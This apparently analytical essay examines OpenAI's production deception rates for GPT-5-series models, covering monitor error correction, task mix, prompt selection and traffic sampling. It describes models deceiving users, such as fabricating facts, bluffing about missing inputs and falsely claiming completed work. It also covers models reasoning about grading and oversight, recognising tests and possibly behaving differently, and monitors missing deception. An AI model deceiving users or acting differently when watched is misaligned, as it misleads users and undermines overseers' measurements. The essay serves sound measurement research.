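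- Safeguards outside the model: were they on? The replayed conversations in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards measure the model alone, while Sheahan and Carroll measured production rates with OpenAI's full set of safeguards running. With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all public use that involves tools for misaligned behavior, a protection that a test of the model alone would leave out.

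## Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

OpenAI's production rates are shares of flagged replies, unadjusted for the monitor's errors. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as the output of a fixed measurement procedure that OpenAI has validated but that may be imperfect. A few wrong flags barely change the result of an honesty test where the model deceives half the time, but the same monitor could produce a rate several times too high in ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception is rare.

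### Why precision doesn't carry over to real traffic

OpenAI has published precision and recall for only one of the monitors behind its overall production rates, the one it used on o3 and GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025. It tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations and estimated 81% precision and 84% recall. It did not say what share of that set was deceptive.

The share of replies that are deceptive affects a monitor's precision, which is the fraction of its flags that are correct. For example, a monitor might flag 84% of deceptive replies and 2% of honest ones. If half of 10,000 replies are deceptive, it flags 4,200 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones, so its precision is 98%. If only 200 of the 10,000 are deceptive, it flags 168 deceptive replies and 196 honest ones, and its precision drops to 46% even though its error rates are the same.

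An 81% precision on the internal set doesn't mean that 81% of the flags in ChatGPT traffic were correct. Recall and the false-positive rate are safer to apply to that traffic. Recall is measured only on deceptive replies and the false-positive rate only on honest ones, so a change in the proportion of deceptive replies doesn't by itself change either number.

### The correction formula

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). It starts from the fact that every flag is either a deceptive reply that the monitor caught or an honest one that it flagged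 by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator scales the result up to allow for missed cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the monitor flagged 6%, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2.1%. The formula gives 3.9 / 77.9, or 5%, which matches the true rate.

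Applying it to GPT-5 requires a false-positive rate, which OpenAI has not published. The table tries four values, with recall fixed at 84%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | GPT-5, 2.1% flagged | o3, 4.8% flagged | o3's corrected rate ÷ GPT-5's | A test with 47% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 2.3 | 56.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 2.7 | 55.7% |
| 1.5% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 5.5 | 55.2% |
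| 2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 28 | 54.9% |

GPT-5's true production rate could be 2.5% or close to zero, depending on the false-positive rate, which differs by only two percentage points between the first row and the last. The 47% in the last column is o3's result on the impossible coding tasks. OpenAI has not published error rates for the grader it used there, so that column only illustrates how the production monitor's errors would affect a high rate. Because the monitor misses some cases, the correction would raise the 47% to about 55% or 56%, depending on the false-positive rate.

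*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents, found a high rate that the correction barely changed. The classifier had a recall of 82.5%, close to that of OpenAI's monitor, and wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless add-ons. The correction raised the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed cases and the false alarms nearly canceled out. If the same classifier had flagged 2.1% of a sample, the formula would have returned a negative rate, which is a sign that the assumed error rates don't apply to the data.

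*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A language model labels the content. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable content as violating, about half of its violation labels will be wrong. Missed cases matter less, because a recall of 90% can lower the estimate by at most a tenth. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, which for GPT-5's 2.1% would be only 0.21%.

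These errors directly affect the gap between tests and production. GPT-5's 17% deception rate on the coding test is 8.1 times its published production rate. If the production rate were corrected for these errors, the ratio would be about 7 with no false positives, 23 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, and 140 with a rate of 2%.

False alarms could also make o3 and GPT-5 look more alike than they are, by adding a similar amount to both models' measured deception rates. From o3 to GPT-5, the measured rate fell by a factor of 5.5 on the browsing test but only 2.3 in production. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1.5% of honest replies from both models, the true improvement in production would also be a factor of 5.5.

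A larger sample doesn't correct for the monitor's mistakes. The usual margin of error reflects only the number of replies, so if the monitor is biased, the margin shrinks around the wrong value as the sample grows. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, the ordinary 95% interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value.

### What the flagged share reveals about the monitor

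A monitor that flags 2.1% of all replies can't wrongly flag much more than 2.1% of the honest ones, because the false alarms alone would then outnumber all its flags. If its false positive rate is exactly 2.1%, the formula gives a true deception rate of zero, meaning that every flag was a mistake.

This limit conflicts with the obvious guess that half of the conversations in the validation set were deceptive. In such a set, the monitor would flag 84 of every 100 deceptive conversations. At a precision of 81%, those 84 would be 81% of all flags, so the monitor would also flag about 20 of every 100 honest conversations. That false-positive rate is almost ten times the limit from GPT-5's traffic.

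Either the validation set was mostly honest or the monitor performs differently on real traffic. The published precision and recall fit a false-positive rate of 2.1% or less only if at most about 10% of the set was deceptive. A difference in performance is at least as plausible, because people who build a validation set often include honest examples that look suspicious, while real traffic contains many requests to reword an email or explain a recipe, where little looks suspicious.

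If 81% of the flags on GPT-5's real replies were correct, the false-positive rate would be about 0.4% and the true deception rate about 2.0%. The published 2.1% would then be about right, because the false alarms and misses would almost cancel. But that would be a coincidence of GPT-5's mix of deceptive and honest replies. With the same false-positive rate, the monitor's precision would be higher on o3, which deceives more often.

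If the monitor is equally likely to flag an honest reply from either model, false alarms can account for at most about 2.1 points of o3's 4.8% rate, so at least 56% of o3's flags were correct. The published rates set no such minimum for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes an earlier deception monitor with a similar mismatch. The monitor was GPT-4o, instructed to look for deception in a reply and its chain of thought. It was 92% accurate on a small internal set. If it had been equally accurate on honest and deceptive replies, it would have wrongly flagged 8% of the honest ones. When OpenAI ran it on about 102,000 replies to synthetic ChatGPT prompts, it flagged only 180, or 0.17%.

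Even that figure overstates clear deception. In 91 of the 180 cases, the model had imagined a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In OpenAI's example, which it doesn't consider deception as such, a model refused to write a study plan for a university application because it thought this would be cheating. Another 46 cases had relatively harmless causes. In the remaining 43, the model made something up and its chain of thought showed some awareness of this. Counting only those would reduce the rate to 0.04%.

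The same limit can be reassuring for narrow categories, because a monitor that flags few replies can't wrongly flag many honest ones. Williams and colleagues found that their monitor flagged 8.3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for false claims of background work, so it wrongly flagged at most about one honest reply in 12,000. But even at half that rate, half of the flags would be wrong.

### Where monitors go wrong on unfamiliar data

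The correction assumes that the monitor's recall and false-positive rate are the same on real traffic as on the validation set. Lee and colleagues show that if this is true, the correction stays accurate even when deception is much more common in one than in the other. The assumption can fail in several ways.

The monitor's recall can change with the mix of deception types. OpenAI notes that its 81% and 84% figures combine different types, some minor and some more serious. Suppose the monitor catches 94% of lies about tools and 64% of concealed uncertainty. If two-thirds of the deceptive examples in the validation set are lies about tools and the rest are concealed uncertainty, its recall on that set is 84%. If those proportions are reversed in real traffic, its recall falls to 74%. In GPT-5.2's traffic, flags for concealed uncertainty outnumbered flags for lying about tools by almost four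 to one.

For a given flagged rate, lower recall implies a higher true rate. With no false positives, GPT-5's flagged rate of 2.1% would mean a true rate of 2.5% at 84% recall but 3.5% at 60%. Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms because they don't appear among the production flags.

OpenAI has tested another monitor, which grades the severity of misaligned behavior in internal coding work, including behavior other than deception. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 card that the monitor's recall was 100% and 99.1% on two constructed datasets, and 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that staff had labeled as severity 3. Recall fell to 69% on 63 real transcripts that staff considered borderline severity 3. The monitor rated 98.2% of these at severity 2 or above, so most of its misses were just below the threshold. Measuring a deception rate also requires a threshold, and much of the deception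 in real traffic may be close to it.

OpenAI also tested how the monitor handles types of misbehavior missing from its instructions, by removing the description of each known type and running the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at least a 2, but it rated fewer than half of them a 3. This matters for production rates because new models can deceive in new ways, as GPT-5.1 did with its calculator tool.

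Long conversations also cause errors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated judge with human review on simulated conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the automated judge caught two of nine recurring problems. It did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than on faults that require comparing several turns, such as losing track of what the customer had ordered. The study is small and comes from the company that built the agent, but a deception monitor must also compare turns to catch a reply that misreports something the model did ten messages earlier.

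In another batch, the check flagged none of 100 conversations, while people confirmed 23 defects. No formula can correct the flagged share when both it and the recall are zero. The check missed the defects partly because its final verdict wasn't connected to the judge's quality scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of those notes led to a failing verdict.

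OpenAI suspects that privacy software caused some of GPT-5.5's flags for fabricated facts. For instance, a user might name their landlord in one message and ask for a letter in the next. If the software deletes the name from the user's message but misses it in the letter, the model appears to have invented it. A validation set might not contain false alarms like this. OpenAI thinks the effect may differ between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so it might not cancel out in a comparison of the two. Fabricated facts account for more than a quarter of the deception flags for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so an error in this category would noticeably change the total.

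A monitor's measured accuracy can also be wrong because of the labels used to check it. In the GPT-5.4 card's scheming test, for example, the monitor and the grader were meant to detect different things, though OpenAI did find a few cases where the monitor seemed to have made a real mistake. If the formula uses error rates from such a comparison, it will correct the production rate toward the grader's definition, which may not be the relevant one.

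### Grading with and without the chain of thought

In tests that OpenAI added to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026, monitors with access to the model's chain of thought were substantially better at inferring its behavior than monitors given only its actions and final answers.

Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader seems to have a smaller effect on deception rates on average. Williams and colleagues used public conversations to estimate production rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The larger loss that Sheahan and Carroll found for concealed uncertainty makes sense because their grader could still see the model's tool calls, which are enough to identify an invented search result but not to tell whether the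 model was unsure of a date.

These results are weaker evidence of the monitor's accuracy than they seem, because the production rates used as the right answers also came from a GPT-5 Thinking grader reading the chain of thought. If that grader makes the same kind of false alarm on public and private conversations, the two rates will match and both will be too high. The tests measure how well one set of flags predicts another, and neither study had people check the production labels.

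The model's reasoning also has to contain the evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that detection depends on the monitored model as well as the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The recall that OpenAI measured in 2025 may therefore overstate recall for newer models.

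### Comparing two models with one monitor

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the model it is judging. Fiedler had language models grade answers to exam questions and scored each judge by its recall minus its false-positive rate. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates to correct both models' results could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

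If OpenAI's monitor keeps its 84% recall in production, its score there is at least 0.82, which seems good by this measure. But a rate as low as 2.1% can still be inaccurate, because one percentage point of false positives would make up almost half of all flags.

Some of OpenAI's comparisons would hold even if the monitor's accuracy differed greatly between models. The production rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. If the two models were equally deceptive, and the monitor had 84% recall on both and no false alarms on GPT-5.2, it would have to wrongly flag about 6% of GPT-5.1's honest replies to produce that gap. Alternatively, with no false alarms on either model, its recall would have to drop from 84% on GPT-5.1 to about 17% on GPT-5.2. Neither is likely, so most of the fall is probably real. The difference between GPT-5's 2.1% and GPT-5.2's 1.6% is much less certain, because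 a half-point difference in the false-positive rate would be enough to produce it.

### Hand-labeling production replies

A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by having people label a random sample of production replies, including both flagged and unflagged ones. Suppose a monitor flags 2,100 of 100,000 replies:

1. Reviewers label 500 of the flagged replies, chosen at random, and find that 350 are deceptive. That suggests about 1,470 deceptive replies among the 2,100.
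2. They label 5,000 of the unflagged replies and find 20 deceptive ones, which suggests about 390 among the remaining 97,900.
3. Adding the two gives about 1,860 deceptive replies, a true rate of 1.9%.

The 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. Labeling 5,500 replies at random without using the monitor would give a margin almost twice as large. The same labels also give the monitor's recall and false-positive rate on real traffic, which here are 79% and 0.6%.

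Reviewers should spend most of their time on the unflagged replies, because there are so many of them. If they had checked only 300 and found no deception, up to about 1% of unflagged replies could still have been deceptive. That would raise the overall deception rate from about 1.5% to 2.4%.

A developer that prefers to use the formula would need a large set of honest replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to study scientific peer review, with 94 negative examples in its validation set. The judge got three of them wrong, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. With so few examples, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. That was precise enough for the study's purpose, but for GPT-5 an interval that wide would be several times the flagged share. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a labeling budget between honest and deceptive examples.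 For a flagged share of 2.1%, a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the rule gives roughly eight honest replies for every deceptive one.

The sample has to come from the traffic that the rate describes. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation examples by the same random procedure as the main sample, because examples chosen for convenience can give misleading error rates. When the measured rate rises suddenly, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts check the most influential ones before accepting the change. Fiedler's results suggest developers should also repeat the labeling for each new model, at least until they have shown the monitor's accuracy is stable.

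Human labels won't fix every problem. If privacy software has removed the landlord's name, a reviewer may also conclude that the model invented it. Reviewers also make their own mistakes. When OpenAI had people check its separate factual-error grader, they agreed with it 75% of the time, and a closer look at the disagreements showed that the grader tended to catch more errors. Deception may be harder to judge than factual accuracy because the reviewer has to compare the reply with pages of reasoning and tool logs. Having two people label each reply independently would at least show how often they disagree.

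## Allowing for the mix of tasks

Even if a monitor made no mistakes, the deception rate in production would depend on what users asked for. It is the average of the rates for each kind of task, weighted by each task's share of traffic.

### How little a rare task adds

The table splits GPT-5.2's traffic into three kinds of request. The first two deception rates are OpenAI's test results. The traffic shares and the rate for everything else are hypothetical, chosen so that the total matches the 1.6% OpenAI measured in production.

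| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Deception rate | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a missing image | 0.2% | 88.8% | 0.18 points |
| Impossible coding task | 1% | 25.6% | 0.26 points |
| Everything else | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.19 points |
| **All traffic** | **100%** | | **1.6%** |

Missing images have by far the highest deception rate but add the least to the total. If GPT-5.2 had matched GPT-5.1's rate of 34.3% on them, the total would be only 0.11 points lower. A rise from 1.2% to 1.3% in the rate for everything else would cancel that out.

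The mix of tasks also explains how test and production rates can move in opposite directions. With the same shares, GPT-5.1's production rate of 7.7% implies a rate of about 7.5% on ordinary requests. A fall from 7.5% to 1.2% on those requests easily outweighs worse results on two rare types.

### How common missing images could be

The limit on missing-image questions is tighter for GPT-5.2 than the 5.5% calculated earlier for o3. If GPT-5.2 deceives users in 88.8% of missing-image cases and the monitor catches every such deception, these cases can make up at most 1.6/88.8, or 1.8%, of traffic. The real share must be well below that, because at 1.8% missing-image cases would account for all of GPT-5.2's deception.

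The limit is higher if the monitor misses some cases. With a recall of 84%, the limit rises to 2.1%. The monitor might also pass answers based on imagined charts, which the test counts. If the monitor flagged only half of the attempts, the limit would be 3.6%.

Rates for single categories give a tighter limit. Williams and colleagues found that 267.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies were flagged for fabricated facts. If all bluffs about missing images fall into that category, missing-image questions make up at most 0.3% of the traffic they sampled. Some bluffs might instead count as concealed uncertainty or misrepresented work, and the limit for all three categories combined is 0.9%.

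This method is informative only when the test rate is far above the production rate. For GPT-5.1, the same calculation allows missing images to make up as much as 22% of traffic, which rules out very little.

Studies of what people ask chatbots suggest that the real share of missing-image questions is far below 1.8%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in the second quarter of 2026 involved multimedia. According to the documentation for OpenAI's usage data, that category also includes creating images and finding or generating other media. The data have no separate figure for image analysis. Missing-image questions would have to equal almost a quarter of all multimedia messages to reach 1.8% of traffic.

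Charts are a small part of what people upload. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) classified over 40,000 conversations from 2024 in which users gave Microsoft's Copilot an image. Analysis of charts, tables and similar data accounted for 1,510 of about 36,800 labels, or 4%. Recognizing objects and reading text were much more common.

If that 4% holds for all multimedia messages, about 0.3% of ChatGPT messages concern charts. If users forgot to attach the chart one time in twenty, about 0.016% of traffic would match OpenAI's test, and those cases would account for less than 1% of GPT-5.2's deception in production. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the figures come from different products and years and the one-in-twenty rate is a guess.

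Charts are only one kind of missing input. Users also forget to attach contracts, paste links that don't open, and ask for summaries of text they never included. None of these studies measured how often this happens, and GPT-5.2 might bluff more or less often in those cases than it does about missing charts.

### The mix differs between products

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. Claude's users are more technical, and computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

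A more technical mix of tasks could change the production rate a lot. If impossible coding tasks made up 8% of the table's traffic instead of 1%, the total deception rate would double to 3.3% even if the model behaved the same way. ChatGPT's 1.6% is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a company that uses GPT-5.2 mainly for programming.

The mix of tasks also changes within one product. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share in which users mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or help with a task, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. The participants do paid online micro-work and don't represent national populations. If a model is less likely to mislead someone describing a bad day than someone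 asking for a report, a shift like this would lower its deception rate in production.

### Prompts selected for past failures

OpenAI's challenging prompts are modeled on conversations in which earlier models had deceived users, which places them between a constructed test and a random sample. The deception rates also fall in between. GPT-5.1's rate was 11.8% on these prompts and 7.7% in production, and GPT-5.2's was 5.4% and 1.6%.

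Selecting prompts that have led to deception raises the deception rate on a test. In a hypothetical case, an old model deceives users in 5% of its replies, and a developer builds a test from the prompts that produced the deceptive replies.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Old model's deception rate | Share of the selected test | New model's deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests | 10% | 33% | 66% | 12% |
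| Routine requests | 85% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| Simple arithmetic | 5% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Hard requests make up 10% of traffic, but they make up 66% of the test because they caused most of the old model's deception. The new model's deception rate is 8.3% on the test and about 4.6% overall in production.

The test also contains no arithmetic, because the old model handled it honestly. But the new model deceives users most on arithmetic, in half of all such requests, perhaps by pretending to have looked up the answer. If it were honest about arithmetic too, its production rate would be about 2.1%, and its test score would still be 8.3%.

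The test also exaggerates the new model's improvement. If the developer ran the old model again on the same prompts, it would score about 22% (not 100%, because some of its deceptive replies were due to chance). The test score therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 from the old model to the new one, while the production rate falls by only about a tenth.

GPT-5.1 may be a real example of this. If OpenAI built the set of challenging prompts from earlier models' failures, few of them would trigger GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. That could help explain why GPT-5.1's rate on those prompts was only 1.5 times its production rate, compared with 3.4 times for GPT-5.2. OpenAI hasn't said which models' failures it used, so this is a guess.

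The effect of selection is much larger for rarer failures. OpenAI has similar sets of prompts for disallowed content, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm. In Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the selected prompts was between about 44 and 940 times the production rate, excluding extremism, where the model had no failures on the selected prompts. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures involving sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the selected prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies in production.

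OpenAI built its bias test from over 600 prompts that often drew biased replies from GPT-4o-mini. It considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it corrects for the selection by dividing the result by ten. A fixed factor wouldn't work for deception, because the ratio between the rate in tests and the rate in real conversations differs too much from model to model.

### Training on tasks like the tests

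OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI's later honesty tests covered the same three kinds of situation as the training: coding tasks that couldn't be completed, broken tools and missing inputs.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test questions out of the training data. It does say that its two test sets for prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in an email or a tool's output, come from the data it used for training. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.8% and 99.6% on them, but those scores don't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

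The change from o3 to GPT-5 looks like what training on the tests would produce. Deception fell by factors of 2.8 to 9.7 on the three tests that resemble the training, but by a factor of only 2.3 in production. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark of flawed and unanswerable questions, the share the model wrongly tried to answer fell by a factor of 1.2.

This pattern has other explanations. An honest model can still score badly on AbstentionBench, and the smaller gain in production could come from false alarms or from the many deceptive replies that don't involve impossible tasks.

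The weighted sum gives a rough check on whether GPT-5 improved only in situations like the tests. The production rate fell by 2.7 points. Deception on missing images fell by 78 points, so missing inputs would need to affect about 3.5% of all traffic to explain the whole drop alone. The same calculation gives 5.4% for broken search tools and 9% for impossible coding tasks. A combination of smaller shares would also explain the drop.

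Those shares seem high for ordinary ChatGPT use, especially for coding, so some of the improvement probably generalized to situations unlike those in training. GPT-5 was also less deceptive than o3 in every category of production deception except missing citations. But GPT-5 can also do more of what users ask, which leaves fewer occasions to bluff, with or without honesty training.

Training against a behavior doesn't always reduce it more on tests than in production. OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. For the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, sycophancy fell by 64% on a fixed test set compared with GPT-4o. In OpenAI's early measurements on real traffic, it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The sycophancy training used conversations representative of real use, whereas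 the deception training used constructed, impossible tasks. This may be why the gains carried over to real use, although one comparison can't establish that.

Several experiments could separate generalization from learning the test:

- OpenAI could leave one kind of obstacle out of training and test the model on it. Its coding test has 11 kinds, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones appeared in training.
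- It could find real conversations in which a search failed and compare the two models there. If deception fell by about the same factor as on the browsing test (5.5), the training worked in real use, and the smaller overall gain would come from the mix of tasks.
- It could train two copies of a model, one with the impossible tasks and one without, and compare their production rates. This would be the most convincing because it also rules out differences in capability.

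### What OpenAI's traffic sample leaves out

The weights also depend on which conversations a developer samples. The ChatGPT sample in Williams and colleagues' June 2026 paper excludes several kinds of traffic, and two of the three impossible-task tests imitate situations common in that traffic.

The most important exclusion for the missing-image test is conversations with file attachments. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* reports OpenAI figures in which uploading an image was more popular than creating one with AI, so this exclusion may remove a lot of ordinary use. The excluded conversations include those where a scan is unreadable, where only one of two files uploads, or where a user asks about page 12 of a document that the model could only partly read. A conversation where someone forgets to attach anything can stay in the sample because it has no attachment.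 The sample therefore includes the closest match to OpenAI's test but leaves out many similar problems that users probably run into more often.

This exclusion might account for some of the gap between the two production figures for GPT-5.2, 1.6% and at most 0.95%. OpenAI didn't say whether the first figure included conversations with attachments. If it did, and 10% of conversations had attachments, GPT-5.2 would have to be deceptive in about 7.5% of those to account for the whole gap. If 5% had attachments, the rate would have to be about 14%. Both rates are possible, but high for a model with an overall rate of 1.6%.

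The sample also excludes Codex and the API, where many long coding tasks happen, including impossible ones. Strict format instructions are probably more common there than in chat, so GPT-5.2's worst test result may matter most in traffic the sample doesn't cover.

Business use is underrepresented too, because the sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of conversations with Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, are for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. OpenAI found that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task when they use it for work. Such requests give a model more chances to claim that it has finished work it hasn't done.

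Public usage statistics can't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out Enterprise and Codex, and OpenAI warns that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use.

The remaining exclusions are Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, and users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People may choose a Temporary Chat or opt out because they are discussing something private, such as their health or a legal dispute. It isn't known whether models deceive these people more or less often than other users.

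### Changes from week to week

A production rate can change while the model stays the same. In the weekly figures from Williams and colleagues, which cover disallowed content as well as deception, the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models. But in the categories that varied most, the largest changes came with a new model.

Besides changes in users' requests and the models' standing instructions, chance probably contributes to the weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. At 11 flags per 100,000 replies, calculator hacking would produce about three flags in a typical week, and chance alone could easily make that one the next week and six the week after. Fabricated facts would produce about 72 flags a week, and chance would usually change that count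 by no more than a quarter.

The season may also affect the mix of tasks. The GPT-5.1 sample runs from mid-November to early December, while the GPT-5.2 sample covers the winter holidays and January. The requests students and office workers make probably change between those periods, so a difference between the two samples isn't necessarily a difference between the models.

A rate measured over only a week or two is therefore a weak basis for comparing models with similar rates. GPT-5's 2.1% is only 1.3 times GPT-5.2's 1.6%, and a different week might have reversed the order. The fall from GPT-5.1's 7.7% to GPT-5.2's 1.6% is much harder to explain by the choice of week.

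OpenAI used A/B tests for its December production figures. In these tests, both models receive requests from similar users in the same weeks, so the mix of tasks has little effect on the comparison between them. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were compared in the same test, a change in the mix can't explain the difference between their rates, though it could still make both rates unusually high or low for the year.

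Developers could also compare models from different periods by applying each model's deception rates to the same mix of tasks, much as statisticians adjust death rates for age before comparing countries. That would require a deception rate for each kind of task, but OpenAI breaks down its published production figures by type of deception, not by what the user asked for.

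## Allowing for models that can tell a test from real use

Adjusting for the mix of tasks assumes that a model responds to a request in a test as it would to the same request from a user. If GPT-5.2 bluffs about missing charts 88.8% of the time in OpenAI's test, the adjustment assumes that it would do so equally often in ChatGPT. But current models can usually recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and in some experiments this changes what they do.

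### How often GPT-5.2 recognizes a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three settings: real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and 22 conventional tests. Fifteen of the tests are for scheming, three for reward hacking, and four for capabilities such as competition mathematics and fixing software bugs.

They used three measures. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Second, a monitor searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the model's work.

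| | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

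The 26.8% comes mostly from one scheming test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs. GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested in 43.7% of those runs. Across the other 14 tests, the pooled rate is about 1.8%, and the monitor found no such statements in eight of them.

In real conversations, GPT-5.2 mentions being tested so rarely that this can hardly affect its production rate. Its deception rate there is 1.6%, and its deceptive replies outnumber its statements of awareness by about 90 to 1. Even if it silently took all 5.38% of these conversations for tests and was honest in every one, its deception rate in the rest would be only 1.7%. Any serious distortion must therefore be in the test rates.

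### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

In a scheming test called Broken Promises, the classifier labeled all 300 transcripts as tests, but GPT-5.2 never stated in its chain of thought that it was being tested. It reasoned about grading or oversight in 5.3% of the runs. The classifier's result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognize this test when asked, but not that it considered the question during the task. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), which introduced this kind of classification, also measured recognition and not its effect on behavior.

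What a model writes can also differ from what its internal activity indicates. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings are public. A simple classifier reading each model's internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. They also gave the models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a public honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which replies showed it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that the results barely correlated.

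Noticing a test changes a model's deception rate only if the model then behaves differently. A model may write "this looks like a test" and still reply as it would to a user, or it may change its behavior without mentioning testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because both models were trained to do this, the experiment shows only that silent awareness can affect behavior, not how often it does in ordinary models.

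Comparing runs where a model recognizes a test with runs where it doesn't can give a misleading picture of how awareness affects deception. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 recognized an alignment test in 14.4% of all its runs but in only 7.2% of the runs where it acted deceptively. Apollo first took this as evidence that GPT-5 behaved better when it knew it was being tested. But some scenarios are both easier to recognize as tests and less tempting than others, which produces the same pattern even if awareness has no effect. Apollo withdrew the claim after it generally found no significant relationship between awareness and deception within individual scenarios.

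A change in labeling also weakened the original pattern. Apollo had counted 57% of runs as deceptive in an impossible coding task where GPT-5 rarely mentioned an alignment test. A stricter definition of deception cut that to 2.1%.

The one scenario with a clear relationship showed the opposite pattern, with more deception in the runs where the model was aware of the test. Apollo noticed that GPT-5 reasoned longer about the ethical conflict when it was about to deceive, which may have given it more chances to mention the test.

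### Experiments that raise or lower awareness

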